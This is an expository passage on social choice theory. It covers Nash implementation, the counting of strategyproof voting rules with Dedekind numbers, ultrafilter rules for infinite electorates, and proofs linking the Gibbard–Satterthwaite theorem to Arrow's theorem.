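Any rule that a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium is strongly monotonic, as the previous section showed. With three or more alternatives, a resolute, onto rule that can be implemented this way is therefore dictatorial. Reny notes this corollary and credits Maskin with reminding him of it. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, had already proved a version in which voters may rank alternatives as equal. They called the theorem behind it "a highly negative result" for planners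 who insist on a unique best outcome at every profile.

The corollary covers any game a designer could invent, with any number of moves of any kind, not just elections in which people submit rankings. Even if the players know each other's preferences, no such game both has an equilibrium at every profile and always produces the plurality winner in equilibrium. A dictatorship is easy to implement by letting the dictator name the winner and ignoring everyone else's moves.

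Requiring only Nash equilibrium instead of strategyproofness gains nothing if voters submit rankings and honesty must be an equilibrium at every profile. The other voters' honest ballots could be any ballots, so each voter's honest ballot must be a best reply to every combination of them. As Dasgupta and colleagues observe, this is exactly strategyproofness. To gain anything from Nash equilibrium, a designer has to use games whose equilibria involve moves other than honest rankings.

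A Nash equilibrium can also elect the wrong winner. Suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority, and all three prefer b. If they all vote for a, this is a Nash equilibrium, because no single voter can change the result. Voting for b is each voter's dominant strategy, but Nash equilibrium does not require voters to use dominant strategies. When voters have strict rankings, a different game can implement majority rule without such bad equilibria, because majority rule is strongly monotonic and satisfies the "no veto power" condition.

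A planner could also accept several outcomes at some profiles, which makes many more rules possible. But players may find it hard to coordinate if different equilibria lead to different outcomes. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore consider games with *interchangeable* equilibria, where each player can take her move from either of two equilibria and the result is always another equilibrium. With strict rankings, all equilibria at a profile then produce the same winner. Suppose instead that one equilibrium produces a and another produces b at the same profile, and that players switch from their moves in the first to their moves in the second, one at a time. Each new combination is an equilibrium, so the player who has just switched cannot prefer the old outcome to the new one, or vice versa. Since her ranking is strict, the outcome has not changed. It is therefore still a after the last player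 has switched, which contradicts the assumption that the second equilibrium produces b. So the rule must be resolute, and with three or more possible winners it is dictatorial.

### Every strategyproof rule

Campbell, Graver and Kelly (2012), in *There are more strategy-proof procedures than you think*, sort the resolute strategyproof rules by the size of their range:

- If only one alternative can win, the rule is constant.
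- If exactly two can win, x and y, the result depends only on which voters prefer x to y, and extra support for x never makes it lose.
- If three or more can win, one voter is a dictator over the range.

Constant rules are obviously strategyproof, and the theorem covers rules with three or more possible winners. The remaining rules have exactly two possible winners, x and y. Since a strategyproof rule ignores the positions of alternatives that cannot win, only each voter's preference between x and y matters. Call a set of voters *winning* if x wins when exactly those voters prefer it to y. Suppose a set is winning and more voters switch to preferring x. Everyone who preferred x to y still does, so the winner cannot change from x to y. Every set that contains a winning set is therefore winning too.

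Conversely, any collection of winning sets with this property gives a strategyproof rule. A voter who prefers x can lie only by not supporting x, which never turns a defeat for x into a victory. A voter who prefers y can lie only by supporting x, which never helps y. For both alternatives to be possible winners, the whole electorate must be a winning set and the empty set must not be.

With three voters, 18 rules for a given pair x and y meet these requirements:

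| x wins if it has the support of | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| at least one voter | 1 |
| at least two voters (majority rule) | 1 |
| all three voters | 1 |
| one named voter | 3 |
| two named voters together | 3 |
| at least one of two named voters | 3 |
| one named voter and at least one of the others | 3 |
| one named voter, or both of the others | 3 |

Real committees use several of these rules. A motion that needs unanimous consent falls under the third row, and a chair with a veto who needs one colleague's agreement to pass a motion falls under the seventh. The fourth row also includes dictatorships, here with a range of two alternatives.

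The lecture notes *Mechanism Design* describe dictatorship and majority rule between two alternatives as the obvious strategyproof rules, and then as the only ones. This conveys the theorem's main idea but leaves out the constant rules and most of the other rules in the table.

### Majority rule between two alternatives

Majority rule, the best-known rule in the table, is the only resolute rule that is anonymous, neutral and strategyproof when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters. A rule is *anonymous* if exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result, and *neutral* if renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Grossi (2021) shows this result in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, using Kenneth May's 1952 theorem.

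Anonymity means that whether a set of voters is winning depends only on its size, so x wins exactly when it has at least some fixed number q of votes. By neutrality, the same q applies to y. If the number of voters is odd, q must be a bare majority, because a smaller q would let both alternatives win at some splits of the vote and a larger q would let neither win at some splits. If the number of voters is even, no rule is both anonymous and neutral, since it would have no way to pick a single winner from a tied vote.

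With three or more alternatives, a majority vote between a fixed pair is still strategyproof, but somebody has to choose the pair. In the five-voter example, c wins by three to two if the ballot offers only a and c, although four of the five voters prefer b to c. The rule does not even satisfy unanimity among all three alternatives, because b cannot win if everyone ranks it first.

Letting the voters' rankings determine which two alternatives reach the final vote makes the rule manipulable if at least three alternatives can win, unless the rule is dictatorial. The final vote is still strategyproof once the pair is settled, but voters may have a reason to misreport their rankings to change which alternatives are in it.

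### Counting the rules

Of the 3³⁶ resolute rules for two voters and three alternatives, only 17 are strategyproof, or about one in nine quadrillion. Three are constant. Twelve have exactly two possible winners, with four rules for each pair of alternatives x and y: voter 1 decides, voter 2 decides, x wins unless both voters prefer y, or y wins unless both prefer x. The remaining two are dictatorships over all three alternatives.

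With three voters there are 216 profiles and 3²¹⁶ rules, a number with 104 digits. Sixty of these rules are strategyproof: three constant rules, 54 two-winner rules (18 for each pair) and three dictatorships over all three alternatives. Twelve of the 60 are anonymous: the constant rules and, for each pair, the three rules that set a minimum number of votes for x.

Campbell and colleagues give the general formula. Let D(n) be the number of collections of sets of voters in which every set that contains a member of the collection is also a member. These are the *Dedekind numbers*, which mathematicians know from the study of logical functions. The first few, from n = 2, are 6, 20, 168 and 7,581. Two of the collections give constant rules, the empty one and the one that contains every set, so each pair of alternatives has D(n) − 2 two-winner rules. With m alternatives and n voters, the number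 of strategyproof rules is

m + [m(m − 1)/2] × [D(n) − 2] + n × [2ᵐ − 1 − m − m(m − 1)/2].

The last bracket counts the possible ranges of three or more alternatives, each of which allows n dictators.

The Dedekind numbers grow extremely fast. For eight voters and five alternatives, Campbell and colleagues arrive at about 5.6 × 10²³ strategyproof rules, which is the surprise in their title. Doug Wiedemann published the exact value of D(8) in 1991, after a calculation that took about 200 hours on a Cray-2 supercomputer. The number of rules is so large because eight voters form 70 different groups of four, none of which contains another. A designer can decide separately for each group whether its support is enough to elect x, provided that all larger groups win and all smaller ones lose. This alone gives 2⁷⁰ rules for each pair, more than 10²¹.

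Only 133 of the surviving rules for eight voters and five alternatives are not two-winner rules, and these are five constants and 128 dictatorships. The total is large because there are many ways to combine votes on a yes-or-no question, so it does not weaken the theorem. When three or more alternatives can win, adding voters only adds possible dictators. The total is also tiny compared with the number of all resolute rules for this case, which has about 30 quadrillion digits.

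Most of the two-winner rules are less eccentric than their number suggests. Campbell and colleagues credit Nejib Zaguia with observing that, in most of them, most of the smallest winning groups are close in size to a bare majority. But few of the rules treat the two alternatives alike. With five voters, there are 7,579 two-winner rules for each pair of alternatives, and Campbell and Kelly count 81 that are neutral between the two. Five of the 7,579 are anonymous, one for each minimum number of votes, from one to five, that a given alternative could need to win. Only majority rule is both neutral and anonymous.

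### Infinitely many voters

The theorem fails if the electorate is infinite. Pazner and Wesley (1977), in *Stability of social choices in infinitely large societies*, proved that such an electorate can have a group-strategyproof rule without a dictator, even when any of three or more alternatives can win. Their rule relies on a mathematical object called an *ultrafilter*. This is a collection of sets of voters, which one can think of as the sets large enough to decide an election, with four properties:

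- The empty set does not belong to the collection.
- If a set belongs to it, so does every larger set that contains it.
- If two sets belong to it, so does the set of voters they share.
- For every set of voters, either that set or its complement belongs to it.

An ultrafilter is *fixed* if it consists of all the sets that contain one particular voter. Otherwise it is *free* and contains no finite set of voters.

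A free ultrafilter on the set of voters defines a rule that elects x if the set of voters who rank x first belongs to the ultrafilter. Exactly one alternative always meets this condition. If two did, their sets of supporters would be disjoint, so the ultrafilter would contain their intersection, the empty set, which no ultrafilter does. If none did, the ultrafilter would contain, for each alternative, the set of voters who do not rank it first. It would then contain the intersection of these sets, which is also empty because every voter ranks some alternative first.

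No group can manipulate this rule. Suppose x wins and everyone in some group prefers another alternative. None of them ranks x first, so the voters who rank x first are all outside the group and keep their ballots. Those voters still form a deciding set, so x still wins. The rule also has no dictator. If one voter ranks x first and everyone else ranks y first, y wins, because a free ultrafilter contains the set of everyone else.

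Nobody can fully specify a free ultrafilter on all sets of voters. Mihara (2001), in *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function*, explains that the standard axioms of set theory do not guarantee that one exists unless they include the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. Mihara gives an explicit rule by assuming that the supporters of each alternative always form a "describable" set, and that the describable sets can be put in a numbered list. The rule goes down the list and accepts a set as deciding if infinitely many voters belong to both that set and every set accepted so far.

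Suppose the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the list begins with the even numbers, the odd numbers and the multiples of three. The rule accepts the even-numbered voters. It then rejects the odd-numbered voters, because none of them are in the first set. It accepts the multiples of three, because infinitely many of them are even. The voters whose numbers are multiples of six can then decide any election together, even if everyone else disagrees. Later sets in the list can shrink this group to an arbitrarily small fraction of the electorate, but it always remains infinite.

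Mihara suggests two interpretations of an infinite electorate. The voters may include all future generations. Or they may be finitely many people whose preferences depend on which of infinitely many states of the world is the true one, with each pair of a person and a state counting as a separate voter. In the second case, each person controls infinitely many ballots and can misreport them together without consulting anyone, so a designer has to worry about manipulation by groups of voters. If each person's preferences are the same in every state, one person always gets her favourite.

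Protection against individuals is much easier to achieve with infinitely many voters. *Serial Dictatorship with Infinitely Many Agents* (Takayama and Yokotani, 2014) describes a unanimous rule whose result never changes when only finitely many voters change their ballots, so no individual can manipulate it. Such a rule can still be manipulated by groups. *Coalitionally strategyproof functions depend only on the most-preferred alternatives* (Mihara, 2000) gives an example. The rule looks for alternatives that infinitely many voters rank first and only finitely many rank last. If there is exactly one, it wins. Otherwise the winner is the alphabetically first alternative that infinitely many voters rank first. Suppose that even-numbered voters rank a b c and odd-numbered voters rank b a c. Both a and b meet the condition, so a wins. If all the odd-numbered voters submit b c a instead, only b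 meets it, and they get their favourite. The earlier proof that strategyproofness implies group-strategyproofness fails here because it changes ballots one at a time, which never finishes when infinitely many ballots must change.

Rules that no group can manipulate are constrained in infinite electorates much as they are in finite ones. If an infinite electorate is divided into a million blocs whose members always vote alike, each bloc acts as a single voter, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that one bloc is a dictator. Mihara uses this argument to prove that, with at least three alternatives, the deciding sets of every onto, group-strategyproof rule form an ultrafilter. In 1972, Kirman and Sondermann had found the same structure behind Arrow's theorem. In their version, which *Arrow’s theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) restates, the ultrafilter is fixed exactly when there is a dictator.

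The third property of an ultrafilter is the one that majority rule lacks. With three voters, voters 1 and 2 form a majority and so do voters 2 and 3, but voter 2, whom they share, is not a majority by herself. When three alternatives can win, a group-strategyproof rule cannot stop there. Suppose that A and B are deciding sets, meaning that an alternative wins whenever all the members of A, or all the members of B, rank it first. Then y cannot win if all the members of A prefer x to y, because they could raise x to the top without lifting anything above y, and y would still have to win. The same holds for B. Now consider this profile, with any other alternatives at the bottom:

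| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both A and B | a b c |
| In A only | b c a |
| In B only | c a b |
| In neither | c b a |

Everyone in A prefers b to c, so c loses. Everyone in B prefers a to b, so b loses. Therefore a wins, although only the voters who belong to both sets prefer a to c. So c can never win when all of those voters prefer a to c. If it did, moving from that profile to the one in the table would change the winner from c to a even though no voter had switched from preferring c to preferring a, which strong monotonicity forbids. The same argument applies to any pair of alternatives, so whenever the voters shared by A and B all prefer one alternative to another, the second cannot win. These voters therefore form a deciding set.

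In a finite electorate, this leads to a dictator. Suppose that no single voter is a deciding set. By the fourth property, everyone except voter 1 is a deciding set, and so is everyone except voter 2. Their intersection, everyone except voters 1 and 2, must then also be a deciding set. Removing the other voters one by one in the same way would eventually make the empty set a deciding set, which is impossible, so some voter must be a deciding set on her own. In an infinite electorate, infinitely many voters remain after any finite number of removals, so the argument never reaches the empty set.

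## Gibbard's route through game forms and Arrow's theorem

In every rule considered so far, voters submit rankings. In real procedures, they may instead grade the alternatives, hand out points, tick the ones they approve of or vote in several rounds. Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers all of these procedures, provided that chance plays no role. His proof uses Arrow's theorem instead of strong monotonicity to show that there is a dictator.

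### Game forms and dominant strategies

A *game form* consists of a set of strategies for each player and a function g that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. It specifies the rules but not the players' preferences. Under plurality with three alternatives, each voter has three strategies. Under *approval voting*, where voters approve as many alternatives as they like and the one with the most approvals wins, each voter has eight. If voters instead give each alternative a whole-number grade from 1 to 10, each voter has 1,000.

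In a procedure with several stages, a strategy is a plan for every situation that may arise. Suppose voters name one of three alternatives in a first round and then choose between the top two. A strategy must specify a first-round vote and a choice for each of the three pairs that might reach the second round, so each voter has 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. If voters can also react to the first-round totals, there are many more.

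A game form is *straightforward* if, for every ranking of the outcomes that a player might have, she has a dominant strategy, one that is a best reply to whatever the others do. It is *dictatorial* if some player can force any possible outcome, meaning that for each outcome she has a strategy that produces it whatever the others do. Gibbard proved the following:

> Every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial.

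The converse is false. Suppose voter 1 may either name the winner or abstain, in which case the others choose by the Borda count. She can force any outcome, but the others have to vote strategically whenever she abstains. Game forms that use chance need a separate theorem, which Gibbard proved in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978).

The customary procedure in Pliny's senate, a vote on guilt followed by one on punishment, is a game form whose three outcomes are acquittal, banishment and death. If a senator who likes banishment best and death least has the deciding vote on the verdict, she should vote for guilt when the second vote will end in banishment, and for acquittal when it will end in death. She therefore has no dominant strategy. Senators do not submit rankings under this procedure, so she cannot misreport hers.

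### Strategic voting without false rankings

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about false rankings, but a game form does not specify which strategy is honest. Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard* that manipulation has meaning only once we add, for each voter, a function that assigns an honest strategy to each of her possible rankings.

Suppose the voters in the five-voter example use approval voting, with ties again going to the earlier letter. Voter 5's true ranking is c b a. If two of the others approve only a and two approve only b, she should approve both b and c, which elects b, because approving c alone would let a win. If two of the others approve only b and two approve only c, she should approve c alone, because approving b as well would create a tie that b wins. Her best ballot includes b in the first case and omits it in the second, so she has no dominant strategy. Yet neither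 ballot misrepresents her ranking, since neither approves an alternative while omitting one she likes better.

A voter can also have a dominant strategy that misstates her opinion. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, describe a voter who thinks well of two candidates and would honestly grade them 8 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the highest total wins, her dominant strategy is to grade them 10 and 1, so grading two candidates is a straightforward game form. With a third candidate, the best grade for her second choice depends on how the others vote. It should be high if the close contest is with her last choice, and low if it is with her favourite.

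A dominant strategy can be dishonest even when voters submit rankings. The rule that elects whatever voter 1 ranks last is not strategyproof, because an honest ballot elects her least favorite alternative. But reversing her ranking is a dominant strategy, and she can force any outcome, so the rule is both straightforward and dictatorial as a game form. Gibbard's theorem therefore goes beyond strategyproofness even for ranked ballots. If at least three alternatives can win and no voter can force every outcome, then some voter, for some true ranking, has no ballot, honest or dishonest, that is always best.

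Dasgupta and Maskin prove that a strategyproof rule with a definite winner cannot use information that rankings leave out, such as how strongly voters feel. Suppose a voter changes her grades but not her order of the alternatives, and the winner changes from x to y. If she prefers y to x, she gains by submitting the new grades when the old ones are honest. If she prefers x to y, she gains by submitting the old grades when the new ones are honest. Dasgupta and Maskin apply this argument to very large electorates by changing the ballots of all voters with the same ranking at the same time.

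### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about *social welfare functions*, which assign a collective ranking instead of a winner to every profile. The ranking must be complete, so that it orders every pair of alternatives, and *transitive*, so that x is above z whenever x is above y and y is above z. The theorem uses two conditions:

- *Unanimity*, here applied to pairs: if every voter prefers x to y, then x is above y in the collective ranking.
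- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on which voters prefer x to y.

> Suppose there are at least three alternatives and every profile of strict rankings is possible. Then every social welfare function that satisfies unanimity and independence is dictatorial, meaning that there is one voter such that, for all alternatives x and y, x is above y in the social ranking whenever she prefers x to y.

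Ranking the alternatives by their Borda scores violates independence. In the Borda manipulation from the first section, a overtook b when one voter changed her ballot from a b c to a c b, although the order of a and b stayed the same on every ballot.

Ordering each pair by majority vote satisfies both conditions when the number of voters is odd, but the result may not be transitive. If three voters rank a b c, b c a and c a b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*.

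### Gibbard's construction

Gibbard's proof extracts a collective ranking from a straightforward game form g with at least three possible outcomes. For each player i and each ranking Pᵢ of these outcomes, choose a dominant strategy σᵢ(Pᵢ). Then

v(P) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ))

defines a voting rule, which is strategyproof by the revelation principle.

The rule v is also unanimous. For any possible outcome x, some combination of strategies produces it. Suppose everyone ranks x first and the players switch from those strategies to their dominant ones, one at a time. A player's dominant strategy gives her an outcome at least as good as her old strategy did, and x is her favourite, so the outcome remains x after each switch.

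More generally, if every voter ranks all the members of a set Z above everything else, the winner belongs to Z. We can prove this by starting from a profile where everyone ranks the same member of Z first, so that it wins, and changing the ballots to the intended ones one voter at a time. If one voter's change moved the winner outside Z, that voter could go back to her old ballot and get a member of Z, which she prefers, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

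To compare x and y at a profile P, move both to the top of every ballot without changing their order there, and put all the other alternatives below them in one fixed order, such as the alphabet. The winner under v is then x or y, and the collective ranking places that winner above the other. (Gibbard also allows players to be indifferent between outcomes. The fixed order then decides between x and y on an indifferent player's ballot.)

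This comparison satisfies unanimity, because if everyone prefers x to y, then x is first on every rearranged ballot and wins. It satisfies independence because the rearranged ballots depend only on each voter's order of x and y.

To prove transitivity, we move three alternatives x, y and z to the top of every ballot, again keeping each voter's order among them. One of them wins, say x. If we then leave only x and y on top, x must still win, because a strategyproof rule cannot change the winner from x to y when no voter has reversed her preference between them. So x beats y, and for the same reason it beats z. Among any three alternatives, one therefore beats both of the others, which rules out cycles.

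The construction can fail when a rule is not strategyproof, as it does for plurality. With x and y on top of every ballot, plurality becomes a majority vote between them. In the five-voter example, this produces the collective ranking b c a, which puts the plurality winner, a, last. The three ballots a b c, b c a and c a b produce a cycle.

For the straightforward game form, Arrow's theorem now implies that some voter k dictates the collective ranking. Voter k also dictates the result of v. If x wins at P, then x beats every other alternative y in the direct comparison, because moving x and y to the top reverses nobody's preference between them. The winner under v is therefore always at the top of the collective ranking, so it is k's favourite.

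We must still show that k can force any outcome in the original game form, where the others may choose strategies that are not dominant for any ranking. Suppose k plays her dominant strategy for a ranking with x first, but the outcome is y. Let all the others rank y first and switch, one at a time, to their dominant strategies for those rankings. No switch can make y lose. At the end, every player is using the strategy that v assigns to her, so v elects y although k ranks x first. This contradicts her dictatorship under v, so the outcome must have been x.

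The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows because a strategyproof voting rule is a straightforward game form in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Nipkow (2009) derived the theorem from Arrow's in a form that a computer can check, in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*. But the game-form theorem can be proved without Arrow's. Since v is strategyproof and unanimous, the proof in the previous section shows that v has a dictator, and the last step above extends her power to the game form.

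### Satterthwaite's correspondence theorem

Gibbard used the collective ranking as a step in his proof, while Satterthwaite proved a separate theorem relating voting rules to social welfare functions. In Eichinger's summary of this correspondence theorem, constructing a strategyproof voting procedure is equivalent to constructing a social welfare function that satisfies independence, *non-negative responsiveness* and *citizens' sovereignty*. Non-negative responsiveness requires that if x is above y collectively, it stays there when a voter moves x above y on her own ballot. Citizens' sovereignty requires that for any x and y, some profile places x above y collectively.

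Such a function gives a voting rule that elects the alternative at the top of the collective ranking. Suppose a voter changes her honest ballot and the winner changes from x to y. The collective order of x and y has reversed, so by independence she must have reversed their order on her ballot. She must have moved y above x, because if she had moved x above y, non-negative responsiveness would have kept x ahead. She therefore honestly prefers x, and lying has given her a worse winner. Vickrey noted in 1960 that independence and non-negative responsiveness imply strategyproofness, and he conjectured the converse.

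Gibbard's construction gives the converse. According to Vlek, Satterthwaite added three things to it. He covered rules under which some alternatives can never win, proved that the constructed ranking satisfies non-negative responsiveness, and proved that the ranking is unique. Any other social welfare function with the same winners must rank x above y if x wins when x and y take the top two places on every ballot. If it satisfies independence, it must then also rank x above y at every profile where the same voters prefer x to y.

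Satterthwaite thought this correspondence gave Arrow's conditions a new justification. Independence especially needs one, because it forbids a collective ranking from using the information that the Borda count relies on. If the correspondence holds, anyone who wants voters to have no reason to lie seems to have a practical reason to accept independence too.

This argument is weaker than it first appears. With three or more alternatives and the unrestricted strict domain, only dictatorships satisfy the conditions on either side of the correspondence. For onto rules, the correspondence therefore pairs n dictatorial voting rules with n dictatorial rankings, and any two sets of conditions that only dictatorships satisfy would be equivalent in the same way. The theorem is still informative because one can prove both directions without knowing that a dictator exists.

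Strategyproof elections also don't require a society to rank all the alternatives in a way that satisfies independence. A club electing a chair, for example, needs only a winner. Suppose a ranking method always puts voter 1's favourite first and orders the rest by Borda score. The choice of winner is strategyproof, but the order of the runners-up violates independence. The correspondence implies only that a different ranking method with the same winners satisfies independence.

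The link also depends on the unrestricted domain. Suppose an odd number of voters choose among a, b, c and d, and every voter ranks either a or b first and the other three in any order. A majority vote between a and b is strategyproof, has no dictator and always elects the alternative that most voters rank first. But every social welfare function on this domain that satisfies unanimity and independence has a dictator. Voters who rank b first can rank a, c and d in any order, so Arrow's theorem yields a dictator over those three. Similarly, there is a dictator over b, c and d. The two are the same voter, because each decides the collective order of c and d. If she prefers a to b, she can submit the ranking a c b d, and by independence this does not affect the collective order of a and b. Then a is collectively above c and c is above b, so a is above b. By the same argument, b is above a if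 she prefers b.

Barberà (2003), in *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*, points out that choosing a winner without a dictator and forming a collective ranking without one are logically independent problems, since some domains allow one but not the other. On the unrestricted domain both are impossible, and both are possible for single-peaked preferences, where voters like alternatives less the further they lie from their favourite along a common line.

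One half of the correspondence holds on every domain. Electing the top alternative of a social ranking that satisfies independence and non-negative responsiveness is always strategyproof, because the proof doesn't need the domain to contain any particular ballot ranking. The proof of the other half does need certain rankings to be in the domain, since it moves arbitrary pairs of alternatives to the top of the ballots. Satterthwaite's justification relies on this second half.

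Dasgupta and Maskin treat strategyproofness and independence as separate axioms. Their version of independence requires that the winner still win if some of the losing candidates drop out. They defend it as protection against vote splitting, which can happen even if every voter is honest, and illustrate this with the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 35% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 25% rank them Kasich, Rubio, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, but either rival would beat him if the other withdrew.

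### How close the two theorems are

Reny prints proofs of the two theorems side by side and concludes that they have the same logical basis. The seven-profile table in the previous section works for both. For Arrow's theorem, the last column shows the top alternative in the collective ranking instead of the winner, and independence replaces strong monotonicity.

The main difference comes after profile 7, where a is on top although only voter 2 prefers it to either b or c. For a voting rule, strong monotonicity then implies that a wins whenever voter 2 ranks it first. For a collective ranking, the argument starts from any profile where voter 2 prefers a to b. Moving c between them on her ballot and to the top of everyone else's does not affect the collective order of a and b. Only voter 2 now prefers a to c, as at profile 7, so a is ranked above c. Everyone prefers c to b, so c is ranked above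 b, and by transitivity a is ranked above b. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so voter 2 is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Eliaz (2004), in *Social aggregators*, objects that Reny still has two theorems, each with its own definitions and conditions. Eliaz replaces them with one theorem about *social aggregators*, which assign a relation between alternatives to each profile. For a collective ranking, the relation is simply the ranking. For a voting rule, the winner is related to every other alternative and no other alternative is related to anything. Each relation must have a best alternative and no cycles. Eliaz proves that an aggregator is dictatorial if it satisfies unanimity and a condition called *preference reversal*:

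> If a is above b in the collective relation at one profile and b is above a at another, then at least one voter prefers a to b at the first profile and b to a at the second.

For voting rules, this is the one-rival condition from the discussion of Muller's note. For collective rankings, independence alone guarantees only that somebody changed her order of a and b, and she might have changed it in the opposite direction. Eliaz uses unanimity and a third alternative to exclude this possibility. Applying the single theorem therefore still requires a separate argument in each setting to show that its condition holds.

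With a 2003 theorem, Barberà explains the resemblance differently, in terms of separate decisions about pairs of alternatives. He calls a rule *local* if it can be split into such decisions, where each depends only on how the voters rank that pair and rules out some possible results, and together they leave exactly one. In Arrow's setting, the decision between a and b rules out every ranking that orders them the wrong way. Under a strategyproof voting rule, the decision eliminates whichever of the two loses when both are placed at the top of every ballot, as in Gibbard's construction, and the winner is the only alternative that survives every decision. The Borda count is not local because it cannot be split into such decisions.

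Decisions made separately can contradict each other, for example when three of them form a cycle that no ranking can match. Barberà proves that if each pair sometimes matters, and other alternatives cannot stop it from mattering, the only way to avoid contradictions is to let one voter's preferences determine every decision. The theorem also allows a collective ranking that is always the reverse of that voter's, which unanimity rules out in Arrow's theorem.

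Barberà also derives Amartya Sen's result that unanimity can conflict with individual rights. Sen requires that at least two people each be able to decide the collective order of some pair of alternatives, which is impossible if one person holds all the power. Barberà acknowledges that this connection is more debatable, because theorists disagree about whether Sen's model captures what rights are.

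*Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root* (Barberà, Berga and colleagues, 2025) weakens Eliaz's condition and extends the result to voters who are indifferent between alternatives. If x wins in one situation and loses to y in another, the weaker condition for strict rankings requires only that some alternative, not necessarily y, has risen above x on somebody's ballot. For voting rules on the unrestricted domain, this condition is equivalent to strategyproofness.

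On smaller domains the equivalence can fail. In one of their examples, two voters use the Borda count and can have only the rankings x w y z, z y w x and y z x w. The rule satisfies the weaker condition, but a voter can manipulate it. If voter 1's ranking is x w y z and voter 2's is z y w x, all four alternatives get three points and w wins the tie-break. If voter 2 submits y z x w instead, x and y tie for first place and the tie-break elects y, which voter 2 prefers to w.

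## Proofs by option sets, by induction and by computer

Gibbard's construction splits a strategyproof rule into comparisons between pairs of alternatives. For a shorter proof, we can consider which outcomes one voter can still bring about once everyone else has voted.

### Option sets

Fix the ballots of all voters except i. Voter i's *option set* contains every alternative that she can make win by submitting some ranking:

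O(P₋ᵢ) = { f(Q, P₋ᵢ) : Q is a ranking }.

Her true ranking has no effect on this set. In the five-voter example, the other four voters give a and b two first places each. Voter 5 elects b by ranking it first and a by submitting anything else, so her option set under plurality is {a, b}. She prefers b, but her honest ballot elects a. Under a strategyproof rule this never happens:

> A resolute rule is strategyproof if and only if, at every profile, the winner is each voter's favourite in her own option set.

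The winner under her honest ballot always belongs to the set, because she can submit that ballot. If she prefers another member of the set, she can manipulate the rule by submitting a false ballot that elects it. If the winner is her favourite in the set, no ballot can get her anything better.

Under a dictatorship, the dictator's option set is always the whole range, and everyone else's contains only the dictator's favourite. Most rules cannot satisfy all the voters in this way at once. With two voters, for example, plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking elects whichever of the two first choices comes earlier in the alphabet. Voter 1's ballot in effect hands voter 2 a menu:

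| Voter 1's first choice | Voter 2's option set |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| b | a, b |
| c | a, b, c |

If voter 1 ranks b first and voter 2's ranking is c a b, then b wins, although voter 2 prefers a, which is also on the menu. We could repair the rule by always giving voter 2 her favourite item on the menu, which here is a. But if voter 1's ranking is b c a, she can now gain by ranking c first. This puts c on the menu, so c wins, and voter 1 prefers c to a.

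### The proof for two voters

Several economists, including Satterthwaite, introduced option sets in the early 1980s. Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, used them in a proof of the theorem that also works for continuous preferences. The proof is simplest for strict rankings of finitely many alternatives.

Take a strategyproof rule for two voters with at least three alternatives in its range, and ignore any alternatives outside that range. Let O(P₁) be voter 2's option set when voter 1 submits P₁. Voter 2 always gets her favourite in O(P₁), so these sets determine the whole rule.

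Voter 1's favourite, x, always belongs to O(P₁). Consider a profile at which x wins, and let Q₂ be voter 2's ballot there. When voter 2 submits Q₂, voter 1 can get x, so her honest ballot P₁ must elect x. So x wins whenever both voters rank it first.

*Voter 2's option set depends only on voter 1's favourite.* Suppose P₁ and P₁′ both have x first, but z belongs to O(P₁) and not to O(P₁′). Let voter 2 rank z first and x second. Voter 2 gets z if voter 1 submits P₁ and x if voter 1 submits P₁′. If P₁ is voter 1's true ranking, voter 1 can get x, their favourite, by submitting P₁′ instead, which contradicts strategyproofness. So we can write O(x) for voter 2's option set whenever voter 1 ranks x first.

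*O(x) is either {x} or the whole range.* Suppose O(x) contains some y other than x but omits some z in the range. Let voter 1's ranking begin x z y and voter 2's begin z y x. Voter 2 cannot get z, so she gets y, her next choice. If voter 1 ranks z first instead, both voters have z on top and z wins. Voter 1 prefers z to y, so she can manipulate the rule.

*The option sets are of the same kind for every favourite.* Suppose O(x) is {x} but O(y) is the whole range. If voter 1's ranking begins y x z and voter 2 ranks z first, z wins. But voter 1 prefers x to z and can get x by ranking it first, so the rule is not strategyproof.

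If O(x) is {x} for every x, voter 1 always gets her favourite and is a dictator. If O(x) is the whole range for every x, voter 2 is the dictator. The last step needs a third alternative. With only x and y, the rule that elects x unless both voters prefer y has O(x) = {x} and O(y) = {x, y}, but it is strategyproof because there is no z that voter 1 could avoid by misreporting.

### From two voters to any number

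*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) gives the cleanest induction on the number of voters. Suppose the theorem holds for n voters, with n at least two, and take an onto, strategyproof rule for n + 1 voters. This rule is strongly monotonic and unanimous. If two of the voters must always submit the same ballot, the result is a rule for n voters that is still strongly monotonic and unanimous, so it has a dictator, who is either one of the other voters or the merged pair.

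If another voter, k, dictates the merged rule, k also dictates the original one. Otherwise, some candidate a wins under the original rule at a profile where k ranks a different candidate, b, first. If the two merged voters switch to identical ballots with a on top, a still wins, because nothing has risen above a. But the two voters now agree, so the merged rule applies and k's favourite, b, must also win, which is a contradiction.

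The other possibility is that, whichever pair we merge, the pair gets its favourite whenever its two members submit the same ballot. Consider a profile where three of the voters have these rankings:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a c b |
| 2 | c b a |
| 3 | b a c |

Every ballot ranks a, b and c above any other alternatives, so one of these three wins. If a wins, voter 2 can copy voter 3's ballot. She already had both b and c above a, so nothing rises above a, and a still wins. But voters 2 and 3 now agree, so their favourite, b, should win. The same contradiction arises if b wins and voter 1 copies voter 2, or if c wins and voter 3 copies voter 1, so one voter must be a dictator.

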